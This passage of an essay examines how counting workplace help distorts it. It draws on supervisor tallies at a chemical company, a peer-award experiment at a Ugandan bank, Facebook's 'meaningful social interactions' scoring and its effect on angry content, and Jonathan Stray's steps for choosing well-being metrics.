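Supervisors made matters worse by relying heavily on how often people helped, which is easier to see than how well they helped. One employee said that finding the cause of a colleague's coding error took hours. Suppose one such error takes four hours to trace. That counts as helping once, while eight half-hour favours in the same time count as helping eight times. The count is accurate, but it favours employees who avoid hard problems.

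The company did not necessarily get less useful help overall. If people helped 30% more often and each occasion was worth 20% less, the total would rise by 4%. The business school's account gives no effect sizes, so it does not show whether the total rose or fell. Help may still decline later, because people who receive superficial help have less reason to return it.

The quality of help seems to matter. In *From Helping to Helpful*, Sheng, Serban and colleagues (2024) found that it predicted individual and team satisfaction and performance, even after accounting for how often people helped. But poor help can be common even where people value helping. Pillemer (2025) describes a firm she calls Glow, whose handbook treated helping as its most important value. In 401 daily diary entries, recipients rated the help as unhelpful in 25% of the episodes where somebody had sought it. Before a firm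 starts counting help, it should therefore find out how much of that help is useful.

Luan and Kim recommend that supervisors consider both the frequency and quality of help, perhaps through regular check-ins and monitoring systems. This might correct the bias towards quick favours, but it would not restore people's sense that helping was up to them, and closer monitoring might weaken that sense further. Pressure from managers can also cause resentment. The University of Arkansas' *Pressure to Help Might Be Causing Harm to Organizations, Study Shows* describes a survey of hundreds of workers that linked managers' expectations of help to stress and worse behaviour towards co-workers.

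### Awards decided by colleagues

A large experiment at a Ugandan bank had much better results. Castro, Ho and Mickeler (2026) studied about 1,000 bankers in 78 branches in *Making Help Visible*. About 60% of a banker's salary depended on individual lending and there was no team bonus, so anyone who stopped to help a colleague risked losing pay. The bankers named the colleagues who often helped them and chose the most supportive one. Supervisors' opinions made up a third of the final score. In a randomly chosen half of the branches, the top 20% received a public award, with no change in anyone's pay.

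Two months later, bankers in those branches were 21% more likely to accept an invitation to write advice for struggling colleagues and 12% more likely to volunteer as mentors. Experts who did not know which branches had given awards rated the advice from those branches over 6% higher for novelty and helpfulness. Bankers there also reported getting more help from their peers. Junior staff nearly doubled their monthly lending, while the output of award winners and top performers did not fall.

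The near-doubling looks large compared with the modest rise in volunteering. The two invitations may have captured only a small part of the extra help, since most of it would have happened in person. Even so, another bank should repeat the experiment before counting on a gain of that size.

Castro and colleagues also varied who would know that a banker had contributed advice. When the researchers promised privacy, 44% of bankers contributed in the branches with awards and 43% in the others. The awards raised contributions by 15% when colleagues would know and by 30% when top management would know. The awards therefore worked through reputation and career prospects. They did not change bankers' willingness to help in private, which crowding out would have reduced.

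After six months, the awards had made it harder for bankers to refuse colleagues' requests. Reported difficulty rose by 0.33 standard deviations in the award branches, and the effect was larger among award winners. A reputation for helpfulness may become a burden if requests keep growing, much as popular Couchsurfing hosts received more messages than they could answer.

Colleagues judged the help at the bank, while supervisors judged it at the chemical company. Someone who receives a useless favour is unlikely to name the giver as their most supportive colleague, but a supervisor may see only that a favour took place. The bank also rewarded help with a certificate instead of making it part of a pay review. And its bankers started with a strong reason not to help, so they were probably like the worker who spends too many hours on counted tasks and can do more good by shifting a few to helping.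 Each of these differences could explain the bank's better result, and an experiment that varied them one at a time would be useful to employers.

Awards can also backfire. Castro and colleagues cite a study in which attendance prizes made employees who had often been late more punctual, but led to gaming and reduced the motivation of some employees who had performed well without them.

### Facebook's count of meaningful interactions

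Facebook tried to score social contact among billions of people. In late 2017 its users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reports that the company responded by announcing it would prioritise posts from friends and family in its News Feed and show fewer from publishers and brands.

Internally, this became a metric called "meaningful social interactions". According to documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and described by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the points for the first half of 2018 were:

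| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had roughly five or more different words. It then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

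Suppose interactions between close friends count in full. A holiday photo that gets 20 likes and two proper comments from close friends scores 80. A political post on which ten strangers each leave an angry emoji and an angry comment scores 105 (10 × 35 points × the 0.3 multiplier for strangers). The metric favoured friends over strangers but gave kind and hostile comments the same weight, so a post that drew enough hostility from strangers could outscore one that friends liked.

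Facebook based the points partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Who responded mattered more to them than how they did so. Facebook also studied whether extra likes or comments led people to write more posts of their own, and used the results to set the scale, so the points partly reflected what would keep people posting. The company put the first version together in just over a month.

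An internal note from November 2019 reports that the change increased interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. But some internal researchers were worried within a year. A memo from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when they had more negative comments. In April 2019, another note reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

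This evidence suggests harm, but it has gaps. Angry readers may both comment and click however Facebook ranks posts, and political parties had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own negative campaigns. The documents also concern publishers and politicians more than friends and family, and do not show whether people got less help or advice from the friends the change was supposed to bring closer.

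Facebook told Metz that the metric was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already affected ranking. It said it had based the metric on extensive research and tested it three times on some users before launch. A spokesperson quoted by Canal Meio said the goal of encouraging interactions between family and friends "remains unchanged", while the formula was constantly being refined.

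The company changed the formula, cutting the angry emoji to 1.5 points and announcing in September 2020 that it would soon be worth nothing. It also planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. According to a planning document, staff had asked the communications team whether zero or half a point for anger would be easier to defend publicly. These changes addressed particular loopholes, but an angry comment could still count as significant if it was long enough.

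Since then, friends have become a small part of what people see. In a competition case decided in November 2025, a court found that Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content, according to SpaceDaily. Most of what they watched was short videos recommended by algorithms. The judge, quoted by Tech Policy Press, said people now tend to share what they find in private messages. The 2018 metric may not have caused this shift, since Facebook was also competing with TikTok. By 2019, Facebook's ranking team had already decided that the metric was no longer effective at getting people to visit more often. Friends may still exchange plenty of advice in private messages, and time spent in the feed is a poor measure of that.

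### Choosing metrics with the people affected

The researcher Jonathan Stray defends measurement in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. He argues that large systems already optimise something, so refusing to measure their effects on people leaves the existing targets in charge. He proposes five steps:

1. Choose a measure of well-being, together with the people the system affects.
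2. Find a related measure for which data exist and which can be predicted for different choices the system might make.
3. Judge the team that runs the system by this measure.
4. Build it into the software where that makes sense, or improve it by other means.
5. Keep checking whether it still fits and whether it causes harm of its own.

For the first step, Stray suggests starting with established surveys that ask people about their life satisfaction, health, income and community. He also points out that a system can take account of people who don't use it. For instance, a home-sharing platform could ask neighbours about short lets in their building, since neighbours leave no reviews.

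Facebook's change is Stray's main example, but it also shows how difficult the second step is. When Stray wrote, the most concrete public description came from Zuckerberg, who said that the company would count interactions that people reported as meaningful. The points system, however, counted an exchange whether or not anyone found it meaningful. Stray also notes that Facebook consulted users about the details but not about which goal to pursue, and that it published no evaluation of the effect on their well-being.

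The results companies have published mostly concern their business. Facebook estimated that a related change to its videos reduced time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. YouTube added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to its ranking, without explaining exactly what they were. When it began to penalise clickbait, people watched less at first, but viewing recovered within months. This suggests that a company can pursue something besides viewing time without a lasting drop in viewing, but it is not evidence that viewers' communities were better off.

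Using several metrics at once is a natural extension. By September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined meaningful interactions with recommended videos, but it did so to win back users rather than protect friendships. The Ugandan awards are more encouraging because they added colleagues' opinions to a system that otherwise rewarded lending. But even a long list of metrics leaves something out, and each added metric gives people another number to pursue. Stray accepts that metrics invite gaming and may have a limited useful life.

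### Weaker targets and unwatched time

Managers can also rely less on the metrics they already have. The formal remedies for an incomplete target are hard to apply to unrecorded conduct, but there are simpler ways to limit the pressure, such as letting workers choose the order of their tasks. The Las Vegas housekeepers' union arranged this for its members, but the effect on help between housekeepers is untested.

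An organisation can also measure help but limit how it uses the results, as the Ugandan bank did by not basing pay on opinions about help. Anonymous surveys that report only team averages would give individual employees less reason to make a show of helping. A manager whose bonus depended on those averages might still pressure staff to give favourable answers.

The simplest option is to leave people some time that nobody tracks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Helping Others at Work Without Burning Out* describes IDEO, a design company known for its helpful culture, where employees can regularly help one another because their main duties do not fill the day. IDEO may also recruit people who like helping, so spare time might not have the same effect in a warehouse or a hotel.

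The factory curtain is better evidence because Bernstein assigned it at random, but it protected people from observation and gave them no extra time. An employer could test privacy and extra time separately and together by randomly assigning teams to three groups. The first would get two hours a week with no counted tasks, the second would keep its normal workload but work without the software that tracks how people do it, and the third would get both changes. After a few months, researchers rather than managers would ask people whether they had received help that solved a problem, and would keep the answers out of performance reviews.
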